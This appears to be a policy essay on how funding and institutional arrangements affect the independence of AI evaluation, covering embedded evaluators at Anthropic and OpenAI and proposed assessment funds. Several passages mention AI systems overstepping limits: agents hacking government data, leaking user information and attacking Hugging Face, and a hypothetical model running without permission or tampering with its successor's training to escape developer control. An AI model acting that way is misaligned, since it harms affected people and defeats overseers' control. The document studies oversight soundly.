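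Humanity AI, a funding coalition whose members include the Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla foundations, announced over $18 million in funding in May 2026. Its priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security, all areas where AI affects people's lives now. A proposal to test how chatbots treat tenants would not have suited Open Philanthropy's requests for proposals but would have a better chance here. The two kinds of funder overlap somewhat, because MacArthur and other traditional foundations have also begun to fund work on AI safety and governance.

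*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper on why evaluation lags in poorer countries, argues that the newest public-interest commitments, including Humanity AI's, pay for awareness of problems instead of checks on actual systems. It estimates that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year dedicated to AI in development work. As far as its researchers know, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. If so, a charity-funded health chatbot could reach patients without being tested by anyone outside the project. The researchers were looking for this gap, since the paper proposes a large increase in auditing, but a funder could easily refute their claim by publishing a grant agreement with such a condition.

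Regulators can also set the subject of work that donors fund. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, granted Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force on tests of whether AI systems manipulate people. The EU AI Office needed the tests before it gained new enforcement powers in August. Apart is better known for hackathons with unpaid participants, who might have explored the subject over a weekend, but the grant made it paid work with a deadline.

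Companies fund safety research with their own interests in mind. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It assigns 31 to improving the use of human feedback in training, 19 to understanding models' internal workings, 10 to robustness and 9 to safety evaluations. It lists none specifically about safety when several AI systems interact, and none about controlling a model that may be working against its developer.

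Delaney and colleagues then considered how each kind of research affects a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful to customers, so a company would have reason to pay for it even if no one there cared about safety. This matches what the interviewee told Reuel and colleagues about product adoption. However, the count leaves out unpublished work, and companies have good reasons to keep some safety research secret. The count is also dated, since METR's 2026 tests of how Anthropic monitors its own agents fall under control, a category in which Delaney and colleagues had found no papers.

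### Four ways that money could influence findings

A funder could influence evaluation by choosing the topics, choosing the people, making evaluators censor themselves, or getting results altered. Critics often switch between these without saying so, although the evidence for them differs greatly.

Funders openly choose topics. OpenAI, for example, commissioned a mathematics benchmark. It is much harder to tell how much such choices change the overall mix of research. A grant for a test of cyberattack skills may fund work that would not otherwise exist, or work the same team would have done with another donor's money.

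Developers are also known to pick the members of their private testing programmes, and foundations to pick the groups they support. Twitter's bias contest showed that the choice of testers can affect what they find, but no one ran the same contest with testers chosen by two different funders. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* shows that the same evaluators recur across developers. If all of them miss a certain kind of fault, many system cards will omit it.

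The evidence for self-censorship is testimony. Longpre and colleagues heard from researchers who had chosen milder tests to avoid trouble with developers. An employee of one developer told Reuel and colleagues that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. The student with the disguised thesis was adapting to an adviser, not to a donor. Such accounts make self-censorship credible, but they can't show how common it is, because there is no published record of studies that were never carried out. A survey could ask evaluators whether they had dropped or delayed a test because of a funder. It would have to be anonymous, and some respondents might not recognise their own caution as self-censorship.

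The claim that funders get evaluators to alter results rests mainly on analogy. In the best-documented AI cases, the developer influenced when or how a result appeared, and nobody showed that an outside evaluator had changed a score. OpenAI's contract delayed the disclosure of its role in FrontierMath, and Arena allowed developers to test several versions of a model and publish only the best score.

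Medicine has much better evidence. A 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies, drew on 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored research on drugs and devices with research funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard measures of a trial's quality did not explain the difference. A sponsor can produce such a difference without falsifying anything, for example by comparing its drug with a weak competitor or leaving disappointing trials unpublished.

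AI evaluators have similar freedom to choose which benchmark to use, how many attempts a model gets and how hard to try to bring out its abilities. A developer that paid for a test could influence all of these choices before anyone ran the model. The medical evidence is therefore a good reason to distrust tests that developers commission of their own products.

The medical finding is weaker evidence about philanthropic funding. A drug company sells the drug in the trial and gains from a favourable result, whereas a foundation that fears a catastrophe might be equally pleased by an alarming one. Anyone applying the finding to such donors would first have to establish which result the donors prefer.

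The Cochrane reviewers could also compare many studies with different sponsors, but AI researchers seldom can, because usually only one organisation has reported a given model's score on a given benchmark. In a direct test, evaluators with different funders would examine the same model for the same fault without seeing one another's results. This would cost more than a normal evaluation, but even twenty such comparisons would be more informative than further debate about donors' motives.

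A related study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), examined about 49,800 AI papers, their funders and their citations. Papers with Big Tech funding made up a declining share of those at top conferences, but other researchers increasingly favoured them in their citations. A company can therefore gain influence over what people discuss while funding a smaller share of the papers. But researchers may cite these papers because the work is good or because it describes widely used models, and a citation doesn't show that the findings favour the sponsor.

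Dave and colleagues built a simulation in which venture capitalists, companies, governments and foundations each use a fixed formula to divide money among AI developers. Governments and foundations share a formula, which favours developers with few incidents and a growing market share. Venture capitalists never support the open-source developer. The simulation can show what would follow if funders behaved this way, but its formulas are assumptions, so it isn't evidence of how a real funder such as the Ford Foundation chooses its grants.

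### Whether funders lead or follow

Researchers may also have picked their subjects first and found sympathetic donors later. In that case, the grants would reflect what evaluators already wanted to do, and losing the money would reduce how much work they do without changing what they study.

The history of the field partly supports this explanation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned such worries into five technical problems, among them systems that exploit flaws in how people reward them. This early work came years before METR or Apollo existed. Volunteers also followed their interests. Masakhane's members built benchmarks for African languages when few people were trying to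 fund such work.

Donors may have helped create the interests they later funded. Bo and colleagues cite Ahmed and colleagues among scholars who have criticised AI safety for excluding outsiders. Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that grew through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforced one another and that FTX's charitable fund strengthened them in 2022.

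Suppose a student reads about AI catastrophe on a forum, follows the advice of a donor-funded careers service and wins a prize in an essay contest. When she applies for a research grant, she sincerely wants to study that danger. Earlier donations paid for much of what formed her plans, even though the funder can truthfully say that it only supported them. Ahmed and colleagues did not study parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in similar depth, so their account can't show whether researchers on bias or privacy came to their subjects differently.

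Changes in the technology have also changed what researchers study. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the share of AI safety papers on understanding models fell from 55.9 percent in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025, while the share on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal AI agent would reason, dropped from 17.6 to 0.6 percent. These shifts followed the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers concrete systems to attack and companies products to defend.

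A falling share doesn't necessarily mean less work. If the field had grown from 50 papers to 2,000, agent foundations would have gone from about 9 papers to 12. Shares also vary more in years with few papers. Still, one donor's taste doesn't easily explain such a large change, because chatbots affected every funder and researcher at once. Among ethics papers, by contrast, fairness stayed near 40 percent and privacy near 22 percent as the same chatbots spread. Perhaps those subjects were already broad enough to include chatbots, or their researchers and funders had more settled interests.

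To separate these explanations, researchers need a case in which funding changed for reasons unrelated to the research. The collapse of FTX in November 2022, when its grantees lost funding, is a good candidate. Researchers could compare what those grantees published before and after the collapse with the output of similar groups that had other donors. If the FTX grantees moved towards the interests of their new funders, that would be evidence that funding shapes what researchers study. If they kept the same subjects but published less, that would support the view that funders choose groups already working on subjects that interest them.

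If funders released anonymous records of applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant, researchers could also compare what the two groups went on to study. The groups should have had similar interests when they applied, so any later difference would probably come from the money.

Until someone does this work, the most plausible view combines the explanations, with funders not inventing most of the concerns but having a large say in which ones get money for salaries, offices and a team that is still there when the next model comes out. For an evaluator, that funding can matter more than where the idea came from.

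### How much of the work is unpaid

The studies above count evaluations, reports, papers, scores and people. Those totals can't be converted into unpaid hours, so they don't show whether much AI evaluation depends on volunteers, as people often say. The EvalEval Coalition, for instance, describes itself as a community of more than 500 people but doesn't say how long they work or who pays them. Its study of social impacts has 35 authors, three of whom listed their affiliation as "Independent". They may have worked unpaid, had private contracts, or had an employer that wasn't involved.

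Headcounts usually exaggerate volunteers' share of the work. Suppose 90 volunteers each give a project five hours in a year, and three employees each work 1,600. Volunteers make up 97 percent of the people but do less than 9 percent of the work. Volunteer work can also be undercounted. If a salaried academic works on a benchmark late at night, her university affiliation makes the work look paid, although nobody gave her paid time for it.

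Most figures for hours spent cover single events, such as the 2023 DEF CON event and the attacks on Anthropic's prototype safeguards. Those hours weren't all volunteer labour in the same sense, since the people attacking Anthropic's safeguards were competing for money. Adding them to a guess about Arena's voters would give a large total that mixed expert attacks with clicks on the better of two answers.

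The ICML mapping suggests a rough upper limit on the share of tests in system cards that volunteers ran. It classed 68 percent of the evaluations as internal, and paid staff presumably ran those, which leaves at most 32 percent for volunteers. The true figure must be lower because the remainder includes evaluations by groups with salaried employees, such as METR and Apollo. This limit doesn't count unpaid work on tests that paid staff run. A developer's engineer may run a benchmark on software that volunteers repair, using questions from hundreds of unpaid experts. Most contributors to Humanity's Last Exam, for example, were unpaid.

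The clearest evidence of volunteer labour therefore comes from particular tests and tools. BIG-bench, Masakhane's benchmarks and the early versions of EleutherAI's harness all relied on it. None of this evidence supports the claim that volunteers do most of the evaluation of frontier models, and the system cards suggest that they don't.

Even research on evaluation relies on unpaid time. Bo and colleagues did not pay the 93 people they surveyed or the 17 they interviewed, because they reasoned that experts would want to help the field. Journals and conferences could collect better figures at almost no cost by asking authors how many hours each contributor worked on an evaluation and who, if anyone, paid for that time.

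## Outside evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. An embedded evaluator is an outsider with employee-like access to an AI company, who can also examine how the company trains its models and what those models do on its own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators in autumn 2026, and each negotiated its own terms.

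Apollo Research argued for this access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the most severe dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might run without permission on the company's computers or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

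### The AI Evaluator Forum and AEF-1

Evaluators had begun to agree on terms before the companies promised anything. The AI Evaluator Forum brings together twelve research organisations, by Bak-Coleman's count, including METR, Transluce and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. Conrad Stosz of Transluce and several colleagues set out the forum's standard, AEF-1, in 2025. It lays down minimum conditions on access, resources, freedom of analysis, payment and the recusal of people with conflicts of interest.

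A shared standard helps evaluators bargain. If one group insists on the right to publish, a developer can hire another that doesn't. The developer gains less by switching when a dozen of the best-known groups ask for the same minimum terms, although it can still hire a firm outside the Forum.

The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites METR's pilot with four developers as an early use of AEF-1. The pilot led to METR's first *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026. The standard can also serve as a template for disclosure. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it plans to use the standard to document the conditions under which its staff work at OpenAI.

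### The September pledges

The pressure for deeper access came from a series of failures in 2026. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that AI agents hacked into government data, swarmed into outside repositories and leaked users' information. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) recounts that autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, and that the details alarmed the field. METR was among the outsiders who investigated. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

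In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, whether or not its competitors did the same. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

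Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is the main weakness of the comparison. A bank can't remove its supervisor for asking awkward questions, and a supervisor who finds a serious problem can call on the regulator's legal powers, while METR can only publish what it finds.

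On 18 September the Forum released an open letter asking all frontier developers to embed evaluators. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the AI sceptic Arvind Narayanan and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. They set minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, range, transparency, protection from retaliation and access. Several signatories run evaluation groups that could gain work from such programmes, including Transluce, SaferAI and Rumman Chowdhury's company. But the conditions would also restrict these groups, for example by barring them from other significant business with a developer they were evaluating.

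Four days later OpenAI published its own list of four areas it wanted assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Bug bounties commonly require the same delay. There is less reason to delay a finding that the company's own safety tests are poor, since nobody can use that to attack its customers.

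### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Anthropic gives the six-person team equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR refuses money from AI companies, so its donors have to pay the team. If all six people earned the midpoint of the salary range METR has advertised for evaluation staff, their pay would total about $197,000 a month. Donors are subsidising a check on Anthropic, one of the world's most valuable companies. Anthropic can't threaten anyone's salary under this arrangement, but METR can expand the work only as fast as it can raise money and find people.

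Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can redact non-public information. The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

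METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Readers can't check reasoning when most of the evidence behind it is missing. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. A sceptic can't rerun the evaluation, as they could with a public benchmark, and can only judge whether METR is competent and honest. METR's independence therefore matters more here than it would for an ordinary test.

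METR publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. NPR reported that METR's assessment of the speed-up also worried people outside the company, some of whom called for new regulation. Anthropic had let METR publish these inconvenient conclusions, but not the evidence behind them.

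### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. It is in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

Anthropic and Accenture are setting up a full-service evaluation practice, which Kalkar and colleagues cite as an example of evaluation that a developer commissions and pays for. In December 2025 the two companies also announced a multi-year partnership to bring Anthropic's model Claude to Accenture's corporate clients. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation that METR and SecureBio don't share, even if its evaluators never discuss a finding with the colleagues who sell Claude.

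Accenture does have a very large workforce, which the nonprofits lack. Six people can't follow everything that happens at a company of Anthropic's size, and Gyges lists METR's small staff among the reasons it can't be a meaningful check.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

By early October OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, amid an accusation that researchers had shared confidential information with METR. The three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI announced its programme in November, Korbak described Altman's pledge as "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

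OpenAI presents the November programme as a beginning. It told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

These accounts don't contradict each other on the accusation itself. An employee can breach a duty of confidentiality by sharing information with an organisation that keeps secrets well, and METR takes secrecy seriously enough to log its own slips and near-misses. An employer can also have a valid reason to dismiss someone and still be reluctant to let outsiders in. The dismissals may affect embedded evaluation whether or not they were justified, because evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. Staff who have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute about METR will probably be more careful about what they tell its evaluators.

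### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators. Apollo and METR had worked with OpenAI before. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
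| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, some of them published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and possibly its monitoring systems | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, no payment |

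Transluce has published the most complete terms. Neither the organisation nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

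The financial relationship is less clear in Goodfire's case. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, because Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers to help them improve their models. That may be useful safety work, but it is closer to consulting than to an independent check for the public.

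All four can publish something, subject to OpenAI's redactions. Apollo also accepted an unusual condition that it can't publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was out of action for a week, for example, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's records. Otherwise it would need OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from errors and gossip, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish what employees say about its failures.

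Several critics say this falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

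Apollo has said the terms don't meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result.

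Apollo went ahead partly because OpenAI agreed to let it explain these limits in public, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the pilot. Meinke's complaint suggests that the right works, since Apollo criticised OpenAI within three weeks of announcing the arrangement. But the right doesn't give Apollo the missing evidence. An evaluator that reports "we could not tell" is being honest, but a company could prefer that result to a clear finding of danger.

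### The agreements against the letter's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want evaluators to have the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. They also want candid, one-to-one conversations with staff. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to meeting these conditions. Transluce says its access to OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo's restricted interviews fall well short of the candid conversations the signatories want.

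The signatories accept redactions only through a time-limited process that protects intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic and OpenAI both have broader rights. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment, and OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information". Anthropic's stated reason, to avoid helping competitors, might still count as protecting intellectual property. Outsiders can't judge whether each redaction was necessary because they can't read what Anthropic removed.

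Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, since Apollo's main argument for embedding is that some of the worst dangers may come from those models. But a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, including those about internal models, and Transluce can take complaints about access or redactions to that committee. The signatories ask for this kind of direct contact with a company's board, so Transluce's agreement meets that part of the condition.

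Both companies have more than one evaluator, as the letter's signatories recommend, but having several doesn't guarantee the range of expertise the signatories want. OpenAI's four all work on alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and none is assigned to test whether ChatGPT treats patients or job applicants unfairly. Anthropic's choice of SecureBio adds expertise in biology, and Hugging Face could widen the range further. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluation inside developers will make this narrow focus normal, while hospitals and employers that use the models still lack the information they need to test them.

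The condition about retaliation is the hardest to check before a dispute arises. The signatories want reasonable protection from lawsuits and funding that will continue even if the findings are unflattering. METR's donors provide such funding, and Transluce loses no fee if OpenAI dislikes its report, but neither evaluator is guaranteed future access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement to the larger one. The published terms explain how to appeal a disagreement, but not who may end the pilot early.

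That condition protects only the evaluators. An engineer who tells them about a problem may have much more to lose, as the dismissals at OpenAI suggest. A company could give staff a way to report problems without asking a manager first, and promise not to punish them for answering approved evaluators honestly. This would cost little and make interviews more valuable.

Under the independence requirement, a developer may pay an embedded evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. The evaluator must keep editorial control and disclose and reduce its conflicts of interest. The developer must not own or govern the evaluator, and the two should have no other significant business together. METR and Transluce go further by refusing fees. Apollo, now a public benefit corporation, sells monitoring tools, so it would conflict with the rule against other significant business if OpenAI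 became a major customer. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic already appears to conflict with that rule.

### Whether the independence is only apparent

An evaluator could meet every condition in the letter and still have close ties to the company through friends, former colleagues and donors. Critics attacked these ties from two directions in autumn 2026.

The first attacks on the evaluators were political. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading developers. Critics also objected to the evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has drawn many people into work on catastrophic AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently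 joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee had just left to work for METR.

METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. That answers the charge about the investigation, but METR has since agreed to assess OpenAI again. The obvious remedy is to recuse the investigator from decisions about OpenAI while the marriage and the board seat continue. OpenAI's protocols for the new pilots also cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which usually means a compulsory wait before someone moves between two organisations.

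AI companies and safety officials gave Curi a more general defence, saying that the research community has always been small and close-knit and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to judging what models can do. This explains why the ties exist but doesn't show that they are harmless. The defence also becomes less convincing as evaluators grow. METR, for example, can now afford to train people who have never worked for a developer.

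The alternatives that the critics and their allies proposed also have conflicts of interest. The White House preferred to let the industry find ways to police itself. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would give each reviewer a reason to exaggerate a competitor's faults and a chance to learn its secrets. Large contractors such as Booz Allen evaluate AI for clients and might hope to sell other services to the same companies. A critic who rejects METR over its friendships should be at least as worried about these commercial interests.

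In a scholarly critique in late November, Bak-Coleman mapped the links between AI companies, charities and the members of the Forum, and found the same names recurring. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires invest in AI companies and give to charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks whether the evaluators have "simply manufactured the appearance of independence".

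His map is good evidence of a close community. He built it with extensive AI help and asks readers to report mistakes, so individual links need checking. The map can't show that any relationship changed a finding, and he doesn't claim it does, since his concern is public trust.

In their defense, METR and Transluce publish their conflicts of interest and refuse fees from the companies they assess. Disclosure helps readers decide how much weight to give a report, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Refusing fees doesn't address Bak-Coleman's main complaint, which is about donors who own shares in AI companies. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold is better evidence of independence than either policy, because METR took a risk by publishing it. But this is only one case, and it was about a threshold rather than the larger question of whether the models were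 dangerous.

The overlap matters most when evaluators are supposed to check one another. OpenAI's four evaluators include both METR and Transluce, and because of Dattani's history with both, their agreement would count for slightly less than agreement between evaluators with no such connection. Developers could reduce this problem by showing the same confidential evidence to a second team with different donors and a different professional background, such as university statisticians or accident investigators. The two teams could then say publicly whether they agreed, without the developers having to publish trade secrets.

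## Laws and payment schemes meant to secure independence

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own embedded evaluators and can decide whether to invite them back. Several proposals would take that choice away from developers. In 2026, US states began passing laws on who may check AI systems, though those laws mostly let developers choose and pay their own checkers.

### How banks shopped for ratings

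A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Rating agencies originally sold their reports to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the companies and banks whose debt they rated. One reason was that investors could get photocopies of the reports without paying for them. The same free-rider problem makes published AI evaluations hard to sell.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged risky home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. If one agency wouldn't give a security the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to another that would, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. Investors relied on the ratings, and when the housing market collapsed, many AAA securities lost much of their value.

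Shopping around produces misleading ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have a 30 percent chance of mistakenly giving a bad security the top rating, and their errors are unrelated. A bank that asks all three and publishes only the highest rating will get a top rating for a bad security about 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66). The agencies then have a reason to become more lenient, because the strictest one keeps losing customers.

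An auditor may also want other work from the same client. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign a rating agency to each new security of the kind that had failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers would still have paid for the rating but would no longer have chosen the agency. The final law left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which studied the idea but never adopted it.

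### A voluntary fund

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund. Each would contribute a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the suggested rate of 0.05 percent, a company that spent $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. Large American companies pay their financial auditors similar amounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would recruit the first members and provide the first money, but an independent nonprofit would run the fund.

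The fund would set entry conditions for assessors, such as good security and red-teaming experience, then choose and pay an assessor for each job. After a set period, it would move assessors to a different company so that they didn't grow too close to one. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

Developers could start such a fund without new legislation. They could also leave it after a damaging report, so an assessor might still worry about offending the largest contributors. When Koivula and Tlaie proposed the fund, Koivula was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which could apply to the fund for work.

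### A compulsory fee

Kalkar and colleagues would make companies pay by law. Their plan relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. It would work as follows:

1. Lawmakers decide which uses of AI are risky enough to need an outside evaluation.
2. An oversight body decides which evaluators qualify as IVOs, and for what kind of work.
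3. A separately governed fund administrator charges companies a fee, on a sliding scale that reflects the expected workload. A publicly accountable body approves the fees.
4. Qualified IVOs bid for each job by submitting a plan of what they would test and how. A committee compares prices only among bids that meet its standards for expertise and security.
5. The company may object that the chosen IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't choose a replacement.
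6. The administrator pays as the IVO completes agreed stages of the work, whatever it finds.

Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. A reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

This plan deals with shopping directly, but most of the institutions it needs don't exist yet. It would also give the administrator a lot of power. If the allocation committee trusted only one approach to testing, evaluators who use other approaches would get no work. Fixed terms and recusal rules for committee members would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

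The four researchers' paper argues that IVOs should examine AI in schools, workplaces and other everyday settings as well as frontier models, which would create more demand for the work the researchers already do. Uma Kalkar and Rumman Chowdhury work for Chowdhury's evaluation company, Humane Intelligence PBC, and Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters are affiliated with the firm Civitaas Insights. Two of the four also run a project that develops ways to test AI in everyday use.

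### An auditing profession

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes a profession of private auditors with access to companies' confidential information. They would examine how a company manages safety and security overall, including for models it uses only internally. Each report would give one of four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best outside testing of early 2026, and the highest would rule out serious deception by the company. According to the paper, the top two levels are not yet technically feasible.

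The proposed rules on independence mostly come from accounting. Lead auditors could not own shares in a company they audit, and their firms would have to keep audits strictly separate from consulting. Staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. Firms should also avoid depending heavily on one client. Other fields often cap one client's share at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. An auditor would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15 percent, and the paper acknowledges that there may be too few frontier developers for such a limit to work.

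An oversight body would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. The paper lists insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a pool run by a regulator as alternatives to payment by the developer, but doesn't say which should be used. It calls for progress on them by the end of 2026. As long as developers pay, they could still look for a lenient auditor, and inspectors would have to catch the leniency afterwards.

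Brundage released the paper when he launched AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits but doesn't plan to conduct them. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026). Its donors include Coefficient Giving, current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers, and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer. The paper describes insurers as natural clients for auditors because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. The argument is reasonable, but two people from the AI Underwriting Company contributed to the paper, as did staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could themselves become auditors. Contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

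### Five companies and one fund

In a hypothetical case, five developers spend $20 billion, $40 billion, $60 billion, $80 billion and $100 billion on AI, and evaluating each of them costs $20 million, or $100 million in total. If each developer hires its own evaluator instead of having a fund do it, an evaluator that offends its client may lose $20 million the next year.

If the developers instead pay 0.05 percent of their spending into a fund, an evaluator that writes a harsh report can still get the next job. The developers contribute $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $50 million, or $150 million in total. The five evaluations still cost $100 million, which leaves $50 million for repeat tests, training and administration.

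Suppose each developer's model has one serious fault, and five evaluators are available, with a 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent chance of finding it. If all five developers hire the most lenient evaluator, it will find an average of 2.5 of the five faults. If the fund assigns a different evaluator to each developer, the evaluators will find an average of 3.5. The gap would grow if competition for clients made the stricter evaluators more lenient.

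The fund also has weaknesses. If it gave every job to one evaluator that never looked for privacy leaks, nobody would find a leak at any of the five companies. The largest developer also pays the fund $50 million, though its evaluation costs only $20 million. If the scheme were voluntary, that developer could leave, which would cut the fund's income by a third.

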